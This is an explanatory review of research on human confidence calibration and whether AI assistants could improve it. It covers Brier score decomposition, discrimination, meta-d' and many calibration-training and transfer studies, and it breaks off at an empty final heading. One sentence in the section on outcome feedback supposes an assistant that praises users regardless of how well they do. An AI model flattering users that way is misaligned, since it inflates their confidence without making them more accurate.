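# Can AI assistants improve the calibration of their human users?

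## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of those answers are correct. The idea applies to any judgement that comes with a degree of certainty, such as a medical diagnosis or an intelligence forecast, and psychologists have studied it for decades. They usually find overconfidence, meaning that average confidence is higher than average accuracy. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players among the exceptions, all of whom get quick feedback on their judgements.

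People now answer questions and make decisions with help from AI assistants that may be more accurate than their users, and some of these assistants state how confident they are in their answers. Users who misjudge their own accuracy may reject good advice or accept bad advice. Regular use of an assistant might also make people better or worse at judging their own accuracy.

Calibration depends on metacognition, the broader ability to judge and direct one's own thinking. A student who rereads a chapter because they realize they haven't understood it is using metacognition. Self-monitoring is the part of metacognition that tracks whether one's current answer is likely to be right.

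### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence can be too high or too low overall. Separately, they can lack discrimination, which is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers also call this ability resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example of how discrimination and calibration can differ. Someone who says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong has perfect discrimination, because the number always shows which answers are correct. But their calibration is terrible, because every answer they give at 99% is wrong. Conversely, someone who knows that they get 65% of quiz questions right, and says 65% every time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

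A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Steyvers and Peters (2025) define it in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every incorrect one.

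### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that people worsen their expected score if they state any probability other than the one they believe.

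The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − discrimination

The parts are calculated from answers grouped by stated confidence. For each group, f is the stated confidence and g is the share of right answers, while c is the share of right answers overall.

- Outcome variance is c × (1 − c). It is largest when a person gets half the answers right.
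- Calibration error is the average of (f − g)², counting each group by its size. Zero is perfect.
- Discrimination is the average of (g − c)², weighted in the same way. Higher is better.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the split in two steps. Within a group, the average squared difference equals (f − g)² plus g × (1 − g). The first term is the calibration error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains within the group. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals the total outcome variance minus discrimination, which is the variance between groups.

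Suppose a person answers 100 questions, giving 90% confidence on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50. They get 35 of the first group right (70%) and 30 of the second (60%). Overall they are right 65% of the time, so outcome variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. They are 20 points overconfident on the first group and well calibrated on the second, so calibration error is half of 0.20², or 0.02. Each group's accuracy is 5 points from the overall 65%, so discrimination is 0.05², or 0.0025. The Brier score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245.

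Suppose the person learns to say 70% where they used to say 90%. Calibration error falls to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.225. Discrimination does not change, because it depends only on how the person sorts the answers into groups, and the groups are the same as before. The table adds two other people who also get 65 questions right.

| What the person says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
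|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 (35 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.245 |
| 70% on 50 (35 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.225 |
| 65% on all 100 (65 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 40% on 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 |

The first person would have scored better by saying 65% every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* states the general rule that confidence judgements are useful only when discrimination is larger than calibration error.

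A person can therefore become calibrated without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters when someone has to decide what to check. Each person in the table has made 35 mistakes. Suppose they each have time to recheck 50 answers and pick those they are least sure of. The people in the second and last rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the person in the second row would find 20 mistakes and the person in the last row would find 30. Checking 50 answers at random would find 17 or 18.

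The two problems also differ in how hard they are to fix. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that an AI system's calibration can often be repaired afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, while better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. Similarly, anyone who knows that a colleague's "90%" means 70% can correct for it, but the correction won't show which of the colleague's answers are wrong. And a colleague who learns to say 70% instead of 90% will be underconfident if the next set of questions is easier.

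The total Brier score can also mislead because it includes outcome variance, which depends on how hard the questions are. This variance is 0.2275 at 65% accuracy and 0.1275 at 85%. If an AI assistant raises someone's accuracy from 65% to 85%, their Brier score may improve a lot even if they are no better at judging how likely they are to be right. Studies that report only the total score cannot rule this out.

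Forecasting researchers use "reliability" to mean calibration error, while Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list it as another name for discrimination. Kelly and Mandel measure miscalibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and average accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Someone who is right 80% of the time when they say 90%, and 70% of the time when they say 60%, would have a gap of zero if they used the two numbers equally often, even though each is off by 10 percentage points.

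### Measuring self-monitoring in the laboratory

Discrimination is hard to compare between people because it depends on skill at the task itself. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who is purely guessing. Half of the guesses are right, but only by luck, so introspection could not distinguish them from the wrong ones. As people get better at a task, they have more information about which answers are right, and their discrimination tends to rise even if their self-monitoring has not improved.

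Psychologists deal with this by using a ratio called meta-d'/d' (d' is pronounced "d prime"). d' measures how well a person can do the task. If the task is to say which of two images is brighter, d' measures how clearly the person can tell them apart, and zero means they are guessing. Meta-d' is calculated from the person's confidence ratings. It is the d' that an ideal observer, who used all of the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce those ratings. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence uses all the evidence behind their decisions. A ratio of 0.7 means 30% of that evidence is lost when they judge their own answers.

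The ratio measures only how efficiently people discriminate. Someone with a perfect ratio could still be badly overconfident, so *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reported average confidence separately.

The ratio also has practical weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data. Meta-d' rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition. Dividing by d' removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, leaving a difference of about 0.2 in the other direction. The ratio was also unstable from one day to the next. The correlation between people's scores on different days was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The ratio is therefore unreliable for ranking individuals,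 though it can still detect an average change in a group. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, far more than most people would complete in an ordinary quiz.

### Two kinds of task

Most calibration studies use one of two formats. In the first, people choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it. Kelly and Mandel asked intelligence analysts whether statements such as "New York-Newark, USA had a larger population than Tokyo, Japan in 2020" were true or false. The confidence scale ran from 50% to 100%, starting at 50% because a guess between two options is right half the time.

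Some experiments collect confidence ratings without percentages, so researchers have to decide what probability each rating represents. Carpenter and colleagues used a four-point scale and scored the lowest rating as a 0% chance of being right and the highest as 100%. But someone guessing between two images has a 50% chance of being right, so a person who honestly reports "very low confidence" on a pure guess earns fewer points on average than one who picks a middle rating. Part of what people learn from such a score may be how to use the scale.

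In a variation, people give the probability of an event, from 0 to 100%, instead of their confidence in an answer. The typical error here is over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than one's knowledge warrants. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measures over-extremity by fitting a curve, the linear in log-odds model. Discrimination here means telling events that happen from those that don't, so it reflects knowledge of the subject as well as self-knowledge.

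In the second main format, people give a range. Kelly and Mandel also asked questions like "What was the population of Toronto, Canada in 2020?" and had the analysts give a lower and an upper bound with 90% confidence. The true value should fall within 18 of 20 such ranges. Other studies use 80% ranges. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them too often.

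The range format cannot show whether people know which of their answers are less reliable, because stated confidence is the same on every question. Someone could get a perfect score by giving 18 absurdly wide ranges and 2 absurdly narrow ones.

The question format can also change whether a person appears overconfident or underconfident, so it makes little sense to call someone overconfident without specifying the task. Before any training, the 70 analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study were overconfident when they gave ranges and underconfident on the true/false statements, although both sets of questions were about city populations.

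### Three judgements that an AI user makes

When a person works with an AI system, there are three different things they can be confident about:

1. how likely they are to be right alone;
2. how likely the AI is to be right;
3. how good their joint answer is.

Confidence in one's own answer, in the AI's answer and in the joint answer each has a different correct value. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and the two together are right 80% of the time. If the person says "80%", they are calibrated about the joint answer, 15 points overconfident about themselves and 5 points underconfident about the AI. The joint accuracy cannot be calculated from the other two alone, because it depends on when the person takes the AI's advice.

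Good decisions require combining the first two judgements. In Li and Steyvers's model, users do best by keeping their own answer when it is more likely to be right than the AI's, and switching otherwise. The model assumes that users are perfectly calibrated about themselves, but real users may not be. Someone who is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time will turn down advice that is right 80% of the time.

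Studies often measure only one of the three judgements, and the choice affects the result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people use AI to solve 20 logic problems and examined the third judgement, how accurately they assessed their own performance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *As Confidence Aligns* that confidence in joint decisions has received little attention, and they measured it separately from people's confidence in their own first answers. When participants predicted people's incomes with advice from an AI, their average confidence differed from the AI's stated confidence by about 8 points for their first answers and about 3 points for their final decisions. Measuring confidence only after the advice would have revealed little about how people rate their own ability.

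Users themselves may also confuse the first and third judgements. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that when people work without tools, the quality of their work is a reasonable guide to their competence, because a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's. With AI help, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, so quality is no longer a reasonable guide.

Whether AI assistants can improve calibration is mainly a question about the first judgement. The most direct way to answer it is to test people without the AI after they have worked with it. If their calibration error is lower than before, working with the AI has helped. Better discrimination would be a more valuable gain, since people would be better at spotting their own mistakes. But AI assistance could also encourage people to defer to the AI's answer whether or not that is warranted. Their joint answers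 might then improve while they lost practice at checking themselves.

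## How feedback changes a person's confidence

Psychologists have trained people in calibration since at least the 1950s. In the basic procedure, a person answers questions and records how confident they are in each answer. They get feedback, either after each answer or after as many as a few hundred, and adjust the confidence they state on later questions. An AI assistant could run the same procedure, so the results of this older training suggest what to expect if it did.

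Feedback takes three main forms. Outcome feedback is the right answer to each question. Performance feedback shows how a person's confidence compared with their accuracy over many questions, often as a graph. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) uses the term "environmental feedback" for instruction about the task itself, such as telling a doctor that a high fever is a sign of pneumonia.

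Outcome feedback contains the information people need to become calibrated, but they have to extract it themselves. Someone who says 90% and turns out to be wrong can't tell whether they were overconfident or unlucky, because even a well-calibrated person gets one such answer in ten wrong. To find out, they would have to remember how their other 90% answers turned out. Performance feedback gives them that record. Environmental feedback should make people's answers more accurate, but it doesn't show them how accurate they have become.

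Training can reduce overconfidence in two ways. People may lower their confidence in all their answers, like the person in the earlier example who learned to say 70% instead of 90%. Or they may get better at telling which answers are likely to be wrong, so that their confidence also shows which ones to check.

A test that mixes easy and hard questions can show whether feedback has improved people's judgment of their own accuracy or only lowered their confidence, because people who have only lowered their confidence will become underconfident on the easy questions. Average overconfidence alone cannot distinguish these two effects. Measuring discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also helps because a general shift in confidence leaves it unchanged.

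### Training with performance feedback alone

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, participants received a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and other measures, and discussed the results with a researcher for 5 to 10 minutes. They never learned the right answer to any question, so their improved calibration could not have come from learning facts.

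Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

The researchers also tested their trainees on other probability tasks. The trainees improved modestly on several related tasks but not on two others. According to Stone and Opel's review, the training did not improve discrimination either. The trainees also learned quickly, which suggests that the lesson was simple. A single graph can show people that their numbers are too high, but learning to recognize their own mistakes would presumably take more practice.

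A follow-up report, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), gives more direct evidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their 24 trainees three months to a year after the training, using 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. They compared these trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight experts, themselves included, who knew the research on overconfidence.

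| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group, but the last row shows that they were no better at noticing which questions were hard. To measure this, the researchers sorted the questions into easy and hard in advance. For example, they counted a question about which of two cities had more people as easy if one city was much larger. They then divided the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy. A perfect score is 1. The trained group's score of 0.30 means that their confidence rose by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

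People with such low sensitivity can be well calibrated on average only at one level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this level was about 78% correct for the untrained group and 63% for the trained group. The trained group got 67% right at the end of their training and about the same share right on the new test. The researchers concluded that the trained group may not really have been better calibrated, and may just have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

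Untrained people said they were certain on 22% of the questions and were right on 85% of those. The trained group said so on only 10% and were right on 96%. This could reflect better self-monitoring, but people who save "100%" for their strongest feelings of confidence will also be right more often when they use it, even if those feelings are no more accurate than before.

All eight experts were underconfident, apparently because they knew that people are usually overconfident and tried too hard to avoid it. Their confidence was more sensitive to difficulty than that of the other groups, but this may not be a result of studying calibration, because they also knew more of the answers and nobody had tested them before they entered the field.

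### Lessons about oneself and lessons about the subject

Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods.

One group then received performance feedback. Each student got a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of explanation that emphasized avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, and a third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table shows the averages before and after training. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

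| Training | Slides | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art history lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Art history lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| None | Hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
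| None | Easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence, although on the easy slides the reduction was not significantly larger than with no training. Feedback did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides but made students more overconfident on the easy ones.

These figures can also be used to check for a general shift in confidence, because the change in average confidence equals the change in accuracy plus the change in overconfidence. Relative to the untrained group, students who received performance feedback lowered their confidence by about 6 points on both the hard and the easy slides, even though they had started out 19 points overconfident on the hard slides and only 4 points overconfident on the easy ones. Better self-monitoring would have lowered their confidence much more on the hard slides than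 on the easy ones.

The lecture raised confidence instead, again by similar amounts on both kinds of slide. Confidence rose by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones, while accuracy rose by 14 and 7. The students knew that they had learned something but could not tell how much it helped with each kind of slide. Stone and Opel think the lecture may have described the features of each period in such absolute terms that students expected to get nearly everything right. They compare this with a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which psychologists' and students' confidence rose much faster than their accuracy as they read more about a patient.

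Performance feedback worked mainly by reducing overly extreme answers. On the second test, the other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answers, while students who had received performance feedback rarely used them and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. But the researchers had advised them to do this, and the students could look at their notes during the test. They may have been following advice rather than judging each slide more carefully.

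The lecture's effect on discrimination isn't evidence of better self-monitoring either. In this task, discrimination means telling later artworks from earlier ones, so it improves when people learn art history.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) tested whether feedback on discrimination would improve it. Participants predicted the results of football games. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence, but feedback on discrimination did not improve any measure. Participants who received discrimination feedback did switch from two-digit to one-digit probabilities and used fewer different numbers.

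The one exception in this literature is a 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, in which performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect a statistical artefact: participants may have started using more levels of confidence, which raises the measured discrimination score even when people are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

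### What people learn from being told the answer

Telling people the true result after each prediction, known as outcome feedback, sometimes makes them less overconfident. *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting* (Fischer, 1982) asked people to predict the grades of 40 college students and found that outcome feedback had no effect. But *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) found that people became less overconfident when they were told the actual inflation rate after each forecast.

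Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback works when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. They cite a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which began with five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who learned the answers were surprised by how badly they had done and were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not learn the answers stayed overconfident. In a study by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because participants felt they were doing better than they were.

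Feedback can change confidence even when it contains no information. In an experiment in *The effect of performance feedback on metacognitive processes*, people made simple visual judgements and were told at random that they had been right or wrong. They were more confident after being told they were right. An assistant that praises its users regardless of how well they do might therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

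*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) is the largest test of whether outcome feedback improves self-monitoring. In two experiments with 518 people, about half learned after every judgement whether they had been right. The feedback made them better calibrated and less inclined to favour one response over another. But even after seven days of training, they were no better at the task or at telling, through their confidence ratings, when they were right and when they were wrong. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy without improving these abilities.

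This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the experiments were large and measured discrimination directly. Participants' skill at the task did not change, so a change in skill could not have masked a change in self-monitoring or been mistaken for one. The result may apply only to perception, because someone who answers a factual question can consider where they learned the answer, while someone who misjudges an image may have nothing further to examine.

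In principle, outcome feedback could be more useful if it took the person's confidence into account, as a scoring rule does. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores each answer as the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what turned out to be true. Someone who says 90% scores −0.11 if they are right and −2.30 if they are wrong. Someone who says 99% scores −0.01 or −4.61. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore gains about 0.1 points when the person is right and loses 2.3 when they are wrong, so it raises their average score only if they are right more than 96% of the time.

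Such scores are not very intuitive. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes rules meant to be easier to learn from, which were designed for a training app called Calibrate Your Judgment. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested the Practical scoring rule, a modified logarithmic rule, in two experiments with 610 and 871 people.

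The participants chose which of two cities had more people and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they had been right, and saw their percentage of correct answers after each block. A third group got the same feedback plus their Practical score on each question and, after each block, how over- or underconfident they had been overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated, but they did not improve more than others.

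This failure is surprising because the third group received much of the information that had helped Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. One difference is that those trainees discussed their results with a researcher. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. If the discussion made the difference, an AI assistant that talks through someone's results might help more than a page of scores, but these experiments did not test that.

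Automated training has had some success. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) trained business students for less than half an hour. In a tournament where 153 students forecast college football games, the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The study was exploratory and much smaller than Martin and Mandel's experiments, and it used a different task, so it doesn't overturn their result.

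### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

In Kelly and Mandel's study, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took Calibrated Probability Assessments, a commercial online course that lasts three to four hours. The course combines outcome and performance feedback on six practice tests with techniques for questioning one's own confidence.

In one technique, the equivalent bet test, people imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that their answer is right, or they can spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Someone who says 80% but would rather spin the wheel must be less than 80% confident, so they should lower the number. Someone who would rather bet on their answer should raise the number. In another technique, the premortem, people assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise their confidence or widen their range.

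After the course, average bias, which is overconfidence minus underconfidence, had fallen from 21 percentage points to 1. Average miscalibration, which ignores the direction of the error, had fallen from 33 points to 19. These averages may be misleading because they combine the ranges, on which the analysts started out overconfident, with the true/false statements, on which they started out underconfident.

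Overconfidence on the ranges fell sharply (d = 1.17, where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes), but the analysts became even more underconfident on the true/false statements (d = 0.37). Their miscalibration on these statements also rose slightly, though this could have been chance. The average bias after the course was near zero partly because the remaining overconfidence on the ranges offset the underconfidence on the statements.

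A general shift towards caution explains both results. Analysts who had learned to doubt themselves would give wider ranges, which contain the true value more often. They would also give lower percentages on the true/false statements, where their confidence was already too low. Better self-monitoring should have raised their confidence on those statements. Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06 for miscalibration), although both tasks were about city populations.

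The study had no control group, so something other than the course might have caused the changes. The second set of true/false statements may have been harder, since accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, but harder questions usually make people less underconfident, and here underconfidence grew. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each test had only 20 questions of each type and individual scores must have been noisy. Kelly and Mandel did not report discrimination, so they could not rule out that the analysts got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones while lowering their confidence overall.

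The course's content may also have contributed. The course taught that most people are overconfident and covered underconfidence much less. Its table of calibration levels had two degrees of overconfidence and only one of underconfidence. In the premortem, people list reasons they might be wrong, but not reasons they might be right. Kelly and Mandel think a course covering both errors might work better. They advise organizations to find out which error their experts make before choosing a course.

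The same advice applies to people who work with AI. Someone who is too sure of their own answers will reject good suggestions from an AI less often if they become more cautious. But if an expert who already underrates their own judgement becomes more cautious, they may start to accept AI answers that are worse than their own.

### A meta-analysis with a more positive result

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*. They combined 83 results from 46 articles, with 5,618 participants, and found that training improved metacognition by an average of 0.585 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

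However, most of these results do not measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Of the 83 results, 60 are scores from questionnaires and interviews, in which people typically describe how they think and learn. Students who have just spent weeks learning to plan and check their work know which answers to these questions sound good, so they may report more checking without being any better at noticing their mistakes.

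| What the studies measured | Results | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and interview scores | 60 | 0.627 | 0.403 to 0.851 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, such as meta-d'/d' | 8 | 0.619 | 0.170 to 1.068 |
| Confidence bias | 7 | 0.490 | 0.083 to 0.897 |
| Discrimination | 8 | 0.327 | −0.056 to 0.710 |

The meta-analysis also combines very different kinds of training. Five of the studies used mindfulness training and 19 used classroom teaching. The other 22 used strategies such as feedback, recall and prompts, usually in a laboratory, and had the largest effects. Training with feedback had an average effect of 0.870, compared with 0.390 without it. But studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many other ways, and most of the results in this comparison are again questionnaire scores.

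Publication bias may also have inflated the average effect. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished. Zhai and colleagues applied a correction that reduced the average only slightly, to 0.571. But they used robust variance estimation, which accounts for multiple results coming from the same study and doesn't correct for missing studies.

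The average effect on discrimination itself is small and could be zero. The result for metacognitive efficiency is the best evidence in the meta-analysis that training can improve self-monitoring, because efficiency takes people's skill at the task into account. That result comes from only five studies, and the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. Carpenter and colleagues reported a gain in efficiency after eight days of training, in which people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Haddara and Rahnev's participants learned only whether each answer was right, which may be why their self-monitoring did not improve.

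## Whether calibration training carries over to other subjects

Calibration training usually uses questions that don't matter to the people taking it, such as which of two cities is larger, so it is worth doing mainly if it also improves their calibration on questions that do matter to them. An AI assistant could quiz users on general knowledge and mark their answers immediately. But at work the right answer may take months to appear, so users would have to rely on what they learned from the quizzes.

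Psychologists call improvement on untrained tasks transfer. Near transfer is improvement on a very similar task, such as judging the brightness of words after practising with shapes. Far transfer is improvement on a task that needs different knowledge or skills. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who train their working memory often improve on closely related tasks, but that evidence for far transfer is less consistent.

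### What would have to carry over

For calibration training to carry over to a new subject, learners have to notice that the new task poses the same problem as the old one, which is that their stated confidence may not match their accuracy. They also have to know how well they perform on the new task, because the right adjustment to their confidence varies by subject.

Suppose someone reports 85% confidence in every answer to a set of history questions and gets 70% of them right. Feedback teaches them to lower their stated confidence by 15 points, and they start doing the same in other subjects.

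| Subject | Share right | Error at 85% confidence | Error at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (trained) | 70% | 15 points overconfident | None |
| Geography | 60% | 25 points overconfident | 10 points overconfident |
| Their own job | 85% | None | 15 points underconfident |

A habit of caution learned in calibration training helps in geography if people are overconfident there, but does harm at work if they are not. Most experiments test people on subjects where they are overconfident, so this habit will usually look like successful transfer. Better self-monitoring would be more valuable, and it should show up on the new task as better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

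Good calibration on a task as a whole may not even hold for its hard and easy items separately. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a 1960 experiment by Clarke in which five people identified words played through noise. After each of 12 practice tests, they checked whether they had got the right share of answers correct in each confidence category. They then appeared well calibrated on average, but tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about easy ones.

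### Practice on several tasks

*Realism of confidence judgments* (Adams and Adams, 1961) reported an early five-day experiment on transfer. On the first day, participants estimated what percentage of a set of blue and red dots were blue. On the second and fourth days they judged whether general statements were true, and on the third they lifted weights blindfolded. Eight people received feedback on their calibration during these four days, and eight did not.

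On the fifth day, everyone did a new task, deciding whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was significantly smaller in the group that had received feedback.

Varied practice may have helped the training carry over. Someone who trains only on city populations might conclude only that they are overconfident about cities, while someone who has been overconfident about dots, weights and general statements has more reason to suspect that they are overconfident in general. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, who practised only on general knowledge questions, improved on some other tasks but not all.

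However, the experiment by Adams and Adams had only 16 participants. In addition, the gap between confidence and accuracy measures only calibration. If the participants were overconfident on all the tasks, those who received feedback could have closed part of the gap just by becoming more cautious.

### From general knowledge to eyewitness memory

Transfer seems more likely if the same people tend to be overconfident in every subject, because training could then change a general tendency. In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) looked for such a tendency in two experiments. In the first, 117 students answered general knowledge questions and then, two to seven days later, questions about two people who had spoken to their class, such as what colour shirt a speaker had worn. In the second, 96 students answered questions about general knowledge and a film clip.

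The table shows how strongly the students' results on one questionnaire correlated with their results on the other.

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average confidence | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Overconfidence | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Calibration score | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Discrimination | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Students who were more confident about general knowledge also tended to be more confident about what they had seen, although they were hardly any more accurate. People seem to have a habitual level of confidence that depends only partly on how much they know. This could explain why overconfidence and calibration were each correlated across the two subjects, but Bornstein and Zickafoose point out that it can't explain why discrimination was too.

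That correlation is weak. Even in the second experiment, discrimination scores on one questionnaire accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those on the other. The true link may be stronger, since scores based on about 50 questions are noisy.

The second experiment also tested feedback. Before the questions about the film, a third of the students read that they had been overconfident about general knowledge. Another third read only that most people are overconfident, and the rest received no feedback. Average confidence was 56% among students who read either message and 69% among those who read neither. Students who read a message were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 17 for the others, but their discrimination was no better.

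The message about people in general lowered confidence almost as much as the personal one (to 58%, compared with 54%), so the students hardly needed to learn anything about themselves. Because they read the message on the first page of the film questionnaire, they also did not have to realize on their own that it applied there. The experiment shows that a reminder can make people more cautious in a new subject, but it is much weaker evidence that they would apply a lesson from one subject to another unprompted.

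The calibration score did not improve either, which is odd given the large fall in overconfidence. Noise may be the reason, because students answered 50 questions using 16 confidence levels, so each level had only about three answers on average. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated student would often seem far off at a given level.

### From general knowledge to engineering

In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues tested whether calibration training carries over to people's own field. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number. The first test had 30 general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses.

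The researchers then emailed 27 of the students a report with a graph of their calibration, a comparison with other participants and a chart of their ranges against the true answers. The report also encouraged them to give wider ranges. The other 27 students, the control group, received no feedback. Two students did badly on a short quiz about the report, so the researchers moved them to the control group, leaving 25 in the trained group and 29 in the control group. Everyone then answered 20 more general knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

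In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge, which was still far from 80%. On the engineering questions, the trained group's share was 50%. The control group's share was around half on all three tests.

The evidence that the training carried over to engineering is mixed. The trained group did no better than the control group on the engineering test, which suggests no transfer. But it did significantly better than on its own first test, by 8 points. That is about half its 17-point gain on general knowledge, which suggests partial transfer.

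The answers differ because the trained group scored lower than the control group before the training. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but it was about as large as the gain. If the trained students were more overconfident at first, the training may have brought them up to the control group's level on engineering. If they were unlucky on the first test, their score would probably have risen towards 50% without any training. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

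They suggest that the cause was recognition failure, which happens when people don't notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they already know how to solve. It is most likely when the two problems look different. In research on analogies, people have overcome it by practising on several different problems or by getting a hint that the old solution applies.

It would be slightly surprising if the students didn't recognize that their training applied to the engineering test, because all three tests asked for 80% ranges and the students received the engineering test straight after their feedback. Babadimas and colleagues think people may think differently about questions in their own field than about general knowledge questions.

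Alternatively, the students may have seen the similarity but thought the lesson did not apply, because they expected to know more about engineering. A hint to use the training on engineering questions would help distinguish these explanations. The hint should be enough if students had failed to make the connection, but they would probably need feedback on their engineering answers if they had overrated their knowledge of the subject.

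### From a short app to football forecasts

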